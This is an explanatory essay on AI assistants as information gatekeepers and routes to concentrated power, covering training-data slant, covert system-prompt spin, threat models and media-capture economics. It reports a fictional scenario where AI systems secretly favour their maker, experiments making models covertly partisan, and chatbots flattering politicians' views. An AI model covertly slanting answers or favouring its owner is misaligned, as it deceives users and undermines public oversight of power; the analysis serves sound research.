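# Control of AI-mediated information as a route to concentrated power

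## What information gatekeeping is and how it could yield power

Information gatekeeping means choosing which information reaches many other people. Newspaper editors, state censors and search companies have all acted as gatekeepers, and the companies that run AI assistants now do too. An assistant here is any AI system that answers questions in its own words, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. As people put more of their questions to a few such systems, whoever controls them gains influence over what the public knows. It is less settled whether a company, an owner or a government could use that influence to gain power illegitimately and then keep it, which depends partly on how assistants produce their replies.

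### From a question to an answer

Suppose a student asks a phone's built-in assistant what happened to Crimea in 2014. Almost any short answer takes a side. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gathered 118 million articles from state media outlets for *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. Russian outlets wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. A controller, meaning whoever can change what the assistant says, can push the assistant's answer toward either wording at seven points.

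The student encounters one of these points, the default, before typing anything. A default is the service that a device or program uses unless the user changes it, and the phone's maker chose this one. Setting the default determines which service answers the student, without changing the answers themselves, and so extends the reach of everything a controller does at the other six points.

Training data shapes much of an assistant's answer. The underlying language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, and the company chooses what goes into that collection. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training data and those that models express, across eight policy issues. Because a correlation cannot show that the data caused the stances, a separate experiment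 is useful evidence. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues further trained Llama-2-13b, an older model that anyone can download, on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. With as few as 6,400 added documents, the altered model gave the more pro-government answer to questions in Chinese nearly 80 percent of the time.

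The mix of sources that AI models learn from can shift even if nobody at an AI company favours state media. Li and colleagues found that, among state-media pages in English web crawls, the share from outlets without editorial independence rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. They attribute the last jump to publishers, mostly independent ones, that barred web crawlers. State media of all kinds made up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English crawls, compared with 17.8 percent in Uyghur, so the effect on AI answers in English may be small.

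The next step is training on preferred answers. In the process that *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes, the model generates several answers to one prompt, human raters rank them, and the company adjusts the model toward the kind of answer that ranked high. The raters apply both the company's written rules and their own judgment. Even under a mild rule such as "prefer neutral wording on territorial disputes", someone has to decide whether "annexed" is neutral.

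The company can also change answers without retraining the model by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every conversation and is usually hidden from the user. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) used only a system prompt to make Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write answers with a covert left-wing or right-wing spin. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates a promise never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar in practice to the old one. Users who cannot see the system prompt cannot directly verify that OpenAI is keeping its promise.

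Many assistants search the web before they answer, which adds two more points of control. The search index determines which pages a search can find, and ranking then picks the few passages that go into the model's input. Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of sources matters, using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and four models from 2024. When they supplied only passages from the outlets of the country whose language the question used, answers in different languages differed more, most of all when the passages came from English-language articles aimed at foreigners. Pooling the outlets of all the claimants made the answers more consistent, but it also made them agree less often with Wikipedia, which served as the standard of accuracy. The researchers have not repeated the test on newer models.

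Finally, the student may get no answer. A classifier can block a question before it reaches the model, a filter can remove or change the reply, and developers can train the model to decline. Timoneda cites an audit by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. In his own experiment, all six systems agreed with users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, but several held back on abortion. This suggests that the systems could take a position and that their developers' choices kept them from doing so on some subjects.

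The student sees none of these steps. Companies only partly disclose them, and Timoneda notes that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

### What a reader can see and check

Gatekeeping is much older than AI, and every form of it hides something. The forms differ in what they leave open to inspection.

| Gatekeeper | What the reader sees | What the reader can check | What stays hidden |
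|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper editor | The same edition as other readers, under a publisher's name | Rival papers' coverage; the paper's own stated norms | Stories the editor dropped |
| Search engine that lists links | A ranked list of sources | Each source, by opening it | Reasons for the ranking; pages missing from the index |
| Social feed | A personal stream of posts | Who posted each item | What the feed left out; what others saw |
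| Assistant | One composed answer, sometimes with citations | The cited pages | Omitted sources, standing instructions, other users' answers |

In *Artificial intelligence and the public arena*, Jungherr and Schroeder (2023) use "assessability" to mean outsiders' ability to judge how such structures work and what effects they have. Newspapers often break the rule separating news from opinion, but readers can notice and complain because the rule is public. AI companies have no comparable commitment to the norms of journalism. An AI summary also holds readers' attention, whereas a list of links would send them to the outlets that did the reporting. Jungherr and Schroeder expect gatekeepers to become stronger as a result.

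*How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* (Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey, 2025) describes two kinds of opacity. Even experts cannot say why a model included one fact and left out another, and companies withhold the data and test results that an outside auditor would need. Marc Faddoul, director of the non-profit AI Forensics, wrote in the Taipei Times in 2026 that gatekeepers have moved from curating to editing, which makes undue influence harder to see.

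This power may be limited because people can check what an assistant tells them. The student can ask for the Ukrainian view, then the Russian one, and open the citations. Researchers can ask an assistant the same question ten thousand times, which they couldn't do with a newspaper editor. But ordinary users may not check. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) summarises one study in which people with a chat interface engaged less with ordinary search results, and another in which people often stayed confident in wrong answers, particularly when they had used chat.

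### Plurality, and a way to measure concentration

A reader's best protection against any one gatekeeper is another gatekeeper. Plurality is the presence of many independently controlled sources of information in a society. Economists have no single measure of it, but they do have a standard measure of how far a few firms dominate a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared percentage market shares. For four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market,

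HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

The index runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000 for a single firm. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise to 3,400.

HHI can make plurality look higher or lower than it is. If all four firms built their assistants on one supplier's model, the index would still be 3,000, even though that supplier could slant every answer through the training data. Conversely, a person who also reads a newspaper and watches television has more sources than the market for assistants suggests. Attention share, a measure from the formal literature on media power, therefore covers all of a voter's news sources.

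### When influence becomes illegitimate power

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out his own will despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to mean the ability to secure outcomes one favours, even when others resist. By that standard, a slanted answer about Crimea is influence but not yet power. Influence becomes power when someone can use many such answers to get a result that others oppose, such as an election victory or the end of an investigation.

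Power is concentrated illegitimately when a few people gain power over the many in ways that evade consent, law or the checks meant to hold them to account. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, offers three tests: whether the process is fair, whether the power stays subject to checks such as courts and a free press, and whether the actor works openly. A company that wins most of the market with a better product passes the first test. If it then secretly instructs its assistant to play down a scandal involving the minister who regulates it, the company fails the test of openness and also weakens a check on the minister. An assistant that disclosed its partisan slant would be harder to fault, since democracies have long tolerated partisan newspapers.

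Anthropic itself controls AI-mediated information, so it has an interest in where these lines are drawn. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the company overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape AI behaviour lies.

### Controllers and their intentions

That power can lie with the company that runs the assistant, a dominant owner, or a state that can compel either of them. Each faces different restraints. A company works through many employees and can lose customers. An owner with enough authority can bypass the staff and the written rules. A state can use law, licences or contracts, and in a democracy it answers to courts and voters. OpenAI ranks its own instructions to its models above those of outside developers and users. Owners and governments have no separate rank, so either would act by changing the company's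 top-ranked instructions.

Smaller gatekeepers operate within the limits a controller sets. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude turn off the model's default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for instance on a site for debate practice.

AI output can be slanted without anyone intending it. Epistemic interference is damage, deliberate or not, to people's ability to understand events and act together on that understanding. Jungherr and Schroeder argue that models pull their output toward the average of past data, which puts challengers of the status quo at a disadvantage even though no one chose this. In the Chinese case that Waight and colleagues studied, the state deliberately shaped its press, and the slant could then reach foreign companies' models through the training data without those companies intending it. Such a state influences an assistant but does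 not control it, because it cannot choose a specific answer or change it quickly.

This distinction matters for power because unintended bias may do great harm to public knowledge without giving anyone a means of control. A controller who notices a convenient bias and leaves it alone falls in between. Readers can rarely tell from the answers alone whether a bias is deliberate, tolerated or unintended.

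### How this route differs from force and automation

Stead and Hobbs list control over what people know and believe as a form of disempowerment, alongside political, economic and military forms. The military and economic routes could both work by replacing people's labor with AI. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies. Anthropic describes this need for "many hands" as a natural check that advanced AI could remove by doing the work instead.

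Gatekeeping leaves all those people in place. The controller still depends on soldiers to obey and voters to vote, but influences what they know when they act. This route therefore needs no robot army or automated economy, and someone could attempt it with the assistants of 2026. It is also more fragile, because people who discover that they were deceived can withdraw their cooperation. Workers and soldiers lose that option once machines have replaced them. The routes can also be combined. For example, a government might use assistants to keep opposition quiet while it builds up other means of control.

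### The five steps

Information gatekeeping through AI assistants leads to lasting illegitimate power only if people rely on the assistants, someone controls the answers, those answers influence people, the influence is converted into power, and that power becomes entrenched. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. For example, an experiment in which slanted answers change opinions does not show whether anyone who controlled the answers could win office that way.

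Reliance requires that many people get much of their political information from a few assistants and seldom check it elsewhere. User counts overstate reliance because they include people who use assistants only for other purposes, such as finding recipes.

To have control, someone must be able to change the answers that matter in the intended direction, and keep doing so without staff, rivals or auditors stopping them. The technical ability to do this is less certain than the seven points might suggest. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec and that training can teach behaviour the company did not intend.

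Altered answers produce influence only if they change what people believe or do, and if that change is still large and lasting enough to matter after people take in information from other sources.

How much power a controller gains from influencing people depends heavily on circumstances. In an election with ten million voters split 51 to 49 percent, just over 100,000 people switching sides would reverse the result. At 60 to 40 percent, it would take more than a million. A controller might also bypass voters and offer politicians favourable answers in exchange for contracts or lenient regulation. For this to work, politicians need only believe that the answers influence voters.

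Entrenchment requires the winner to keep power after opponents work out what happened. Stead and Hobbs describe this stage as a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse, and they list dependence on AI systems as one way to reach it. For instance, a government that had gained office with the help of one AI assistant could ban the others, making the public more reliant on the assistant the government controls.

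## Written threat models: what they claim and where they disagree

A threat model describes how a harm could come about, including who would act, by what means, and why the usual defences would fail. Researchers who worry about AI and concentrated power have written several, and nearly all include information control. The models differ on whether it would be the main cause of someone's rise, an aid to someone who rises through wealth or force, or a means of keeping power already won. The arguments are mostly about conversion into power and entrenchment, the two steps for which direct evidence is hardest to get. They can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not how likely it is.

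*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a sensible standard for judging these threat models. Concentrated influence is not by itself permanent disempowerment, so a threat model also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why society's ways of correcting mistakes fail.

### An aid to people who seek power by other means

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, wrote one of the most detailed arguments, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, for a group that advises people on careers. She describes three dynamics: power grabs, in which someone uses AI to seize an institution; economic forces, which make a few actors rich enough to bypass institutions; and epistemic interference. Her case for including epistemic interference has four premises:

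1. Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful today.
2. Most people therefore have reason to stop it, but they can do so only if they understand what is happening and can coordinate.
3. Anyone seeking power has a matching reason to disrupt that understanding and coordination.
4. Advanced AI could make the disruption much more effective, and could cause some of it without anyone intending to.

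The first premise is open to doubt. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that AI might make owners of capital so rich that the leading players could buy off potential opponents. They could then concentrate power openly, without needing to deceive anyone.

Hadshar names four factors that could weaken public understanding. Companies and governments may hide what their AI can do. Progress may become so fast that only people with the best systems can follow events. AI advisors may favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody thought about what the training rewarded. People with superior AI could also run persuasion campaigns, for instance by approaching each member of Congress with personalised arguments and offers of help with re-election. Only biased advisors require control over an assistant's answers, so the other three factors could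 do damage even if every public assistant were honest.

She illustrates the argument with a fictional scenario in which a company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029 and pulls ahead. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council, and Apex uses its lead to obtain three of the nine seats and supply the council's computer systems. By 2032 the president wants to block a merger between Apex and another firm, Paradox AI. The council's systems, which secretly favour Apex, produce economic models that predict collapse if he does. Citizens who ask their own assistants, usually built by one of the two firms, hear that the merger serves the national interest, and the proposal to block it fails. By 2035 the firms' systems filter government briefings, news analysis and personal advice, and hardly anyone can see how much power the firms' executives hold.

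Apex wins its council seats by having better AI, not by slanting answers. The filtering then protects and extends its position. The scenario assumes that outsiders cannot detect the bias and that the two merging firms supply most people's assistants. Hadshar calls the scenario stylised and concludes that epistemic interference in isolation "probably won't" produce extreme concentration, though it could contribute. The experts she consulted disagreed about which of the three dynamics matters most. She worries mainly about the dynamics combining, since wealth can buy control over information and a confused public is less likely to resist either wealth or force.

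The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, cited work by Hugo Mercier and others which found that most people still get their news from mainstream outlets and are harder to persuade than many assume. Hadshar replied that she expects AI to become the intermediary between people and the world, but this doesn't address whether people are hard to persuade. Qureshi also doubted that people would trust ChatGPT about OpenAI. Hadshar partly agreed, saying that blatant bias might drive people away from assistants altogether, so she worries more about bias too mild to provoke that reaction. She added that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect moderate concentration of power at most.

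### A stronger case from coups and democratic decline

In April 2026 Hadshar gave information a larger role in a short note, *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*. She wrote it in half an hour as a deliberately one-sided case for tools that help people reason and coordinate, such as software that traces where a claim came from. The argument also implies that if better public understanding would block a seizure of power, someone planning one has to prevent that understanding.

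Hadshar says control of information has historically played a significant part in both coups and democratic decline. On coups, she relies on Singh, who describes them as coordination games in which each soldier or official wants to end up on the winning side. Plotters who control what people believe about the outcome can therefore succeed with very few troops. In 1967, for example, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, according to the 80,000 Hours profile.

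The evidence on democratic decline is more mixed. Hadshar cites Boese and colleagues, who found that freedom of expression and the freedoms of civil society usually decline first. She acknowledges that Levitsky and Ziblatt put the capture of courts and law enforcement first, and that Sato and colleagues put the separation of powers first, media freedom second and elections last. If leaders usually silence critics before they weaken the courts, information control may help to cause the decline. If they weaken the courts first, information control looks more like a way to protect gains already made. Even a consistent order would not show that information control causes the decline, since leaders might attack the press first only because it is the easiest target.

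Hadshar then asks what would happen if everyone correctly understood their own interests. She considers four routes to democratic decline described by Riedl and colleagues, and thinks such a public would effectively block several of them.

| Route | Where it tends to occur | Examples | Would a well-informed public block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of the legislature | A strong party | India, Turkey, Hungary | Usually, because the party needs a majority |
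| Popular votes that override other institutions | A populist president | Venezuela | Usually, because the president needs a majority |
| Power grab by the executive | Weak opposition parties and institutions | Tunisia, Brazil | Not always, because a strong executive can act first and ignore the public |
| Collusion among elites | Weak parties, civil society and state | Indonesia, Guatemala | Not always, because officials and private actors can collude against the public |

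On this analysis, leaders who need a majority usually have to mislead the public, unless most people benefit from the concentration of power. Misleading the public is not enough without a strong party or a populist president, so the note is compatible with the profile's "probably won't". The note's starting condition is also far stricter than any real electorate could meet. Hadshar answers that helping a few groups, such as journalists, lawyers and key decision-makers, may be enough.

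She thanks Ben Stewart and John Bridge for the scepticism that prompted her to write, but doesn't give their reasons for it. The only commenter complained that she had never defined "epistemic intervention". She apologised and pointed to Forethought's sketches of possible tools.

### The rival view: leverage matters more than information

Other writers give reasons for doubt. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* objects that the most common warnings, about deepfakes and bot swarms, describe manipulation within a political system whose balance of power stays broadly the same. Tech Policy Press' *AI Inequality and Democratic Backsliding* focuses on property, control over assets, and how AI shifts the balance between labour and capital.

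*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the "many hands" argument to citizens in general. As AI replaces their work, thought and participation, they lose leverage over their leaders in several areas at once. Two of the paper's seven threat models concern beliefs. Similar AI models could narrow the range of ideas that people express, and personalised assistants could harden the views each user already holds.

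A general strike shows how the two accounts differ. Workers who could shut down the economy will not strike over an election the government has rigged if they never learn of the fraud, whereas workers replaced by machines have no labor to withhold even if they know about it. Information control would therefore matter most before automation has gone far, while people could still resist if they saw the need. This timing fits Hadshar's view that epistemic effects matter more if AI develops slowly, because they take time to build up.

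### Gaining power, using it and keeping it

Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration allows for both accounts. In their definition, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched.

Stead and Hobbs treat information control as a way of exercising power, since it can weaken the public debate that democracy depends on. They leave it out of their main mechanisms for acquiring power, which are unequal access to AI models, unequal access to chips and data centres, and the ability to combine AI with other advantages. Yet an AI system's owner who won an election by slanting its answers would be acquiring power, not just exercising it. The omission may not be deliberate, since Stead and Hobbs say their lists are not exhaustive.

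Besides dependence on AI systems, the third part includes another mechanism that could involve assistants. Values built into assistants could persist after a leader dies or public attitudes change.

Hadshar thinks information control alone is unlikely to be enough to concentrate power. Stead and Hobbs do not say how likely this is, but their definition leaves the possibility open because it allows the power an actor acquires to be purely epistemic, meaning control over facts and knowledge.

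### Loops that improve or degrade public reasoning

Forethought argues that society might fail to correct itself because of feedback loops. People who have good information and reasoning tools can recognise better ones and adopt them, as happened in the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment. Bad conditions can also sustain themselves. For example, cults often make members cut off the friends and relatives who might raise doubts.

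AI adds two feedback loops. First, text that today's models write becomes training data for later ones, so errors and slants can carry over. Second, early assistants shape what users expect, which determines what kind of assistant companies can sell. If people get used to flattering answers, a company that offers blunt ones may find few customers.

Distortion can only build up if it spreads faster than people correct it. In the past, it needed willing accomplices and provoked more opposition as it grew. People also learned to distrust bad sources and found new ways to check claims. Forethought argues that AI could do the accomplices' work cheaply and change the information environment faster than people adapt. People's suggestibility still has limits, and they can compare what they hear with events or with reports from other countries, though Forethought thinks AI might weaken those checks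 too. It offers no measurements of how fast distortion spreads or how fast people correct it and adapt.

It also leaves open whether a controller would escape the effects. Leaders whose own AI systems learned from polluted public information might lose track of reality along with everyone else. Or they might keep accurate information for themselves, which would make their advantage last longer.

### Influence through officials

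Whoever controls an AI assistant could influence a government through the officials who use it, without having to reach millions of voters. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* examines this route in Germany, Switzerland and the UK. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. The British government released seven questions its technology secretary had asked ChatGPT, then refused broader requests as "vexatious".

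AlgorithmWatch's most dramatic example is the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025, which matched a formula that several chatbots suggested. It concedes that nobody can prove the connection, and it does not claim that officials hand over their decisions to chatbots.

Small tests showed that a model's advice can shift easily depending on who is asking or who is making an argument. Researchers sent a model emails, supposedly from two politicians' offices, asking what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supports. The model favoured strong regulation when the politician was centre-left and caution when the politician was centre-right, with medium confidence each time, although both emails asked for an evidence-based answer. In another test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power 0.78 out of 1 when it came from a university institute and 0.58 when it came from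 a foundation that opposes nuclear power. Many people would instead give extra credit to an argument that had persuaded an opponent. The researchers did not find such shifts every time.

These results are better evidence of unreliability than of control. A model that tells each politician what they seem to want to hear strengthens existing divisions, whereas someone seeking control would want to move all politicians in one direction. AlgorithmWatch's concern about convergence is closer to the threat model. If many officials put similar questions to the same few systems, their matching conclusions may look like an independent consensus. Checking each document for factual errors would not reveal this, because the skew would be in what every document left out.

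### A slower route, and the means to take it

Governments also need information from the public. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (Jackson and Woolley, Journal of Democracy, 2025) predicts that politicians will increasingly use AI in place of real communication with voters, which would break the feedback between rulers and ruled. This feedback was vulnerable before generative AI. In 2017 a US regulator received 22 million comments on internet rules. According to Jackson and Woolley, telecoms companies' automated accounts sent about a third of them, and a single student sent another third.

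The second prediction is that AI will concentrate wealth until democracy is only a façade. Technology billionaires might prefer to keep the façade, because a strong autocrat would threaten their independence. The third is that AI summaries will take readers and revenue from news organisations while a few technology companies gain control over public debate. The public would then lose the reporting it needs to check an AI assistant's answers just as it came to rely on them.

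Jackson and Woolley place these dangers years or decades away. They think people who doubted that a flood of AI fakes would help propagandists much in 2024 turned out to be right. They also insist that policymakers can still avoid all three outcomes, and that policymakers lack the will to do so more than they lack ideas.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, point out that the training which stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Of the methods available to a controller, filtering the training data changes a model most deeply but costs the most, while a new system prompt costs little but has only a superficial effect. Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026), in *Information Access of the Oppressed*, identify a motive for using such methods, which is that authoritarian governments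 have long tried to capture whatever people use to find information. Both papers cite cases from China and the United States in which governments or owners tried to steer AI output. These cases show that controllers have the means and sometimes the will to do so, but neither paper traces in detail how they would turn altered answers into lasting power.

### Could assistants expose a power grab?

The same technology could work against a person seeking power. Forethought describes possible assistants that trace claims to their origins, show how accurate a politician has been, and gather evidence from public sources for anyone who asks. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said she expects AI to make finding the truth much easier for everyone. She still expects governments and large companies to have an advantage, because they have more data, more computing power and first use of the best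 models.

An assistant's effect depends heavily on who controls it. In the Apex scenario, a widely used assistant from an independent company could have told citizens what was wrong with the merger. Even then, people would have needed to know that others had heard the same thing. If a coup is a coordination game, an officer who learns privately that it is failing may still obey the plotters, because he cannot tell what his colleagues know. A newspaper's front page informs everyone at once and lets each reader know that the others have seen it. Because assistants answer each person privately, they may be better at informing individuals than at helping them act together.

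### What would count against each view

The disagreements are partly empirical, and different observations would weaken different claims.

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Information control can win power by itself | People who dominate the news repeatedly fail to win power unless they also have money, a party or armed support |
| It mainly helps people who already have wealth, office or force | Someone with little of these gains power chiefly by slanting what people read |
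| It mainly protects power already won | Leaders usually secure the media before the courts and legislature, and fail when they cannot |
| Leverage matters more than information | Publics with plenty of economic leverage accept power grabs that they do not know about |
| Bad information environments reinforce themselves | Users soon leave an assistant after someone exposes its slant, and rivals gain by being more accurate |
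| Officials are an effective target | Records show that officials seldom adopt an assistant's advice, or that they routinely compare several assistants |

Hidden bias is harder to test for. In Hadshar's scenario the evidence is too subtle for outsiders' models to detect, so an audit that found nothing would not count against it. But she sets the scenario in a future where one company's AI is far ahead of everyone else's. Today researchers can compare an assistant's answers with those of its rivals, and employees can leak its instructions. A slant large enough to swing elections would have to stay hidden from both groups for years.

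## Formal models of media capture and influence

In what economists call media capture, a government or private interest secures favourable coverage, or silence, from outlets that it need not own. A government that wants to hide a scandal has to silence everyone who could expose it, and models of capture estimate what that silence costs and when a ruler can afford it. These estimates bear on both how someone gains control of information and how they convert that control into power. Models of influence put limits on how many votes a source could swing or trace how a slant spreads from person to person. All these models show what follows from a set of assumptions, but most predate AI assistants, and their assumptions may not fit assistants.

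### The price of silence

The standard model comes from Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*. An incumbent politician, who may be good or bad, faces re-election, and voters cannot yet tell which she is. If she is bad, the media may obtain proof, and every outlet then holds the same proof. She can offer each outlet something in return for silence. The outcome depends on four quantities:

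- n is the number of independent outlets.
- a is the audience prize, meaning the revenue that the story brings in. Outlets that publish it share the prize equally.
- τ (tau) is the transaction cost, or what the incumbent spends to give an outlet a benefit worth 1.
- r is the value of re-election to the incumbent.

The benefit can be cash, like the bribes that Peru's intelligence chief paid to broadcasters, or favourable regulation. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media and highest for private media with many small shareholders. τ is also low when an outlet's owner has other businesses that the government can help.

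If all n outlets have agreed to stay silent, any outlet that breaks the agreement becomes the only one with the story and earns a. Each outlet will therefore refuse any benefit worth less than a, which costs the incumbent τa to provide, so silencing all of them costs nτa. Compensating each outlet only for the a/n it would earn if all of them published would cost τa in total, however many outlets there were, but outlets would reject that offer.

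Silencing only some of them would be a waste, because Besley and Prat assume that one honest outlet informs every voter. The incumbent therefore buys either all the outlets or none, and capture occurs only while

n ≤ r/(τa).

If re-election is worth 100 to an incumbent and each outlet costs 8 to silence, silencing twelve outlets costs 96, which is worth paying. Silencing thirteen would cost 104, so the incumbent silences none and all thirteen publish.

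Besley and Prat also let companies decide whether to enter the market. High start-up costs keep the number of outlets low, which makes capture easier. This is a concern for AI assistants because leading models are expensive to train. Having many outlets still helps prevent capture if the government can offer only access, such as an interview with the prime minister, because an interview is worth less to each outlet when many others get one.

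Data from 88 countries fit the model. Where the five largest newspapers had more than 75 percent of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn against reading this as cause and effect. Long-serving rulers may have had more time to concentrate the press.

### Where assistants may not fit

The assumption that one honest outlet informs everyone fits assistants least well. Rivals can repeat a newspaper's scoop, but assistants answer in private, so a person who relies on one may never learn that another answers differently. Capture would then be easier, because an incumbent would need to silence only enough sources to keep a majority uninformed.

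Besley and Prat also assume that outlets can hide news but cannot fabricate it. They left fabrication out because voters would then have to work out who was lying, which requires a much more complex model. An AI assistant, however, can invent claims or cast doubt on true ones. *The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) describes one attempt to model fabrication, by Vaidya and Gupta, in which two outlets can be cheaper to capture than one if the government has a good chance of discrediting bad news. Fabrication therefore probably makes capture easier too, but the model's voters never suspect a deal between politicians and the media. Voters who knew that assistants could lie might stop believing an assistant's praise of the government.

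The third assumption is that the politician does not own the outlets. A politician who owns an outlet does not have to bribe it, but he still loses the revenue that the story would have earned. In the example with thirteen outlets, owning one reduces the total bribes from 104 to 96. Capture then becomes worthwhile if the lost revenue is no more than 4. Ownership therefore makes capture easier, but an owner with many independent rivals still has to bribe them.

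The audience prize and n may also differ for assistants. Scandals sell newspapers, but people may choose an assistant for its help with work and hardly notice whether it covers a scandal. If the audience prize were so small that silencing each source cost 2 instead of 8, the incumbent could afford to silence fifty, although the risk of losing customers once the deal came out would push the price back up. Because n is the number of independent controllers, not brands, a deal with one supplier might silence every assistant that runs on its model. But newspapers and broadcasters count too, so capturing every assistant would not be enough while they could still inform most voters.

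The model explains how an incumbent keeps office, but it does not cover a company that seeks power with no government favours to hand out.

### When more outlets are cheaper to buy

Trombetta and Rossignoli change two of the assumptions. In their model, only some voters look for political news. The rest pick one outlet for its sport or gossip and learn of the scandal only if that outlet reports it. An outlet's profits also rise faster than its readership. The incumbent now needs to keep only half the voters uninformed.

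The table applies their formula to a case in which 40 percent of voters look for political news and profits rise with the square of readership. Costs are in units of what a single outlet would earn if it had every reader, with no transaction cost.

| Outlets in the market | Outlets the incumbent silences | Total cost | Total cost in Besley and Prat's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
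| 3 | 3 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.28 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.31 | 12 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.10 | 60 |

With up to five outlets, competition protects the public as Besley and Prat predict. With six, the incumbent can leave one unbribed and still win. That outlet informs the 40 percent who look for political news and a sixth of everyone else, which makes exactly half, and Trombetta and Rossignoli assume that the incumbent wins a tie. The other outlets also accept smaller bribes, because an outlet that refused would no longer have the story to itself. As the number of outlets grows, the total cost of the bribes falls toward zero.

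This result depends on both changes. If most voters look for political news, the incumbent again has to silence every outlet, and if profits rise only in proportion to readership, the cost does not fall to zero. Trombetta and Rossignoli offer some evidence that competition weakens outlets financially, citing a study by Cagé in which a new newspaper reduced the circulation of existing ones by nearly 20 percent. Many people who use an assistant for recipes or coding probably resemble the voters who come across politics by accident. Nobody has shown that AI companies' profits rise faster than their number of users, as the result requires.

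An audience divided by language can also make capture easier. In *Product Diversity and Ethnic Fragmentation* (Gennaioli 2008, preliminary draft), people read only outlets in their own language. If a country has five language groups of equal size, each with four outlets, the incumbent can keep 60 percent of voters uninformed by silencing the twelve outlets that serve three groups. If everyone could read every outlet, the incumbent would have to silence all twenty. Each outlet is also cheaper to silence when audiences are divided, because its scoop would reach only a fifth of the population. Differences in taste make capture harder, because they support more outlets, and anyone can read any of them if the news is important enough.

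AI assistants could lower the barriers between groups by translating foreign news. They could also raise those barriers, because the same assistant can respond differently depending on the language, as Google's chatbot did with questions about Putin. Whoever controls an assistant could therefore keep one group uninformed without making the service worse for anyone else.

### Attention share

Control of an outlet is worth more if its audience has no other source of news. Andrea Prat proposed a measure of this, attention share, which is the average, over all voters, of the fraction of each voter's news attention that goes to one source. If voter i spends h hours on source s out of a total of H hours of news, and there are N voters, then

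attention share of s = (1/N) × the sum of h/H over all voters.

Prat illustrates it in an essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, with an imaginary country of 20 million citizens. Ten million of them get all their news from one television channel, TV1. Five million divide their time equally between a second channel, TV2, and a newspaper. The last five million divide theirs equally among TV2 and three other sources. Both channels have ten million viewers, so ratings would show them as equals. Their attention shares are very different:

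TV1: (10 × 1) / 20 = 50 percent

TV2: (5 × 1/2 + 5 × 1/4) / 20 = 18.75 percent

The same figures give the maximum number of votes a source could control. Suppose a share v of voters is credulous, and each credulous voter follows the advice of one of their sources, chosen with probability proportional to the attention they give it. The chance that source s controls a particular voter's choice is then v × h/H, and the average over all voters is v times the attention share of s. If 20 percent of voters are credulous, TV1 controls at most 10 percent of the vote, or 2 million votes, and TV2 at most 3.75 percent, or 750,000.

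These numbers are upper bounds because Prat chose each assumption to make the source as powerful as possible. *Media Power* (Prat 2015) assumes that the owner cares only about getting one candidate elected, not about profit or reputation. In the worst case, voters do not suspect bias or switch to another source, and no rival owner promotes the opposing candidate. Some of the votes that a source controls would have gone to its candidate anyway. Prat writes that the result does not mean media companies "can or will exert" so much influence. When he replaced the worst case with effects that researchers had measured for Fox News and newspapers, his estimates fell roughly tenfold. By these lower estimates, News Corp, which then controlled Fox, still had a 9 percent chance of swinging a US presidential election.

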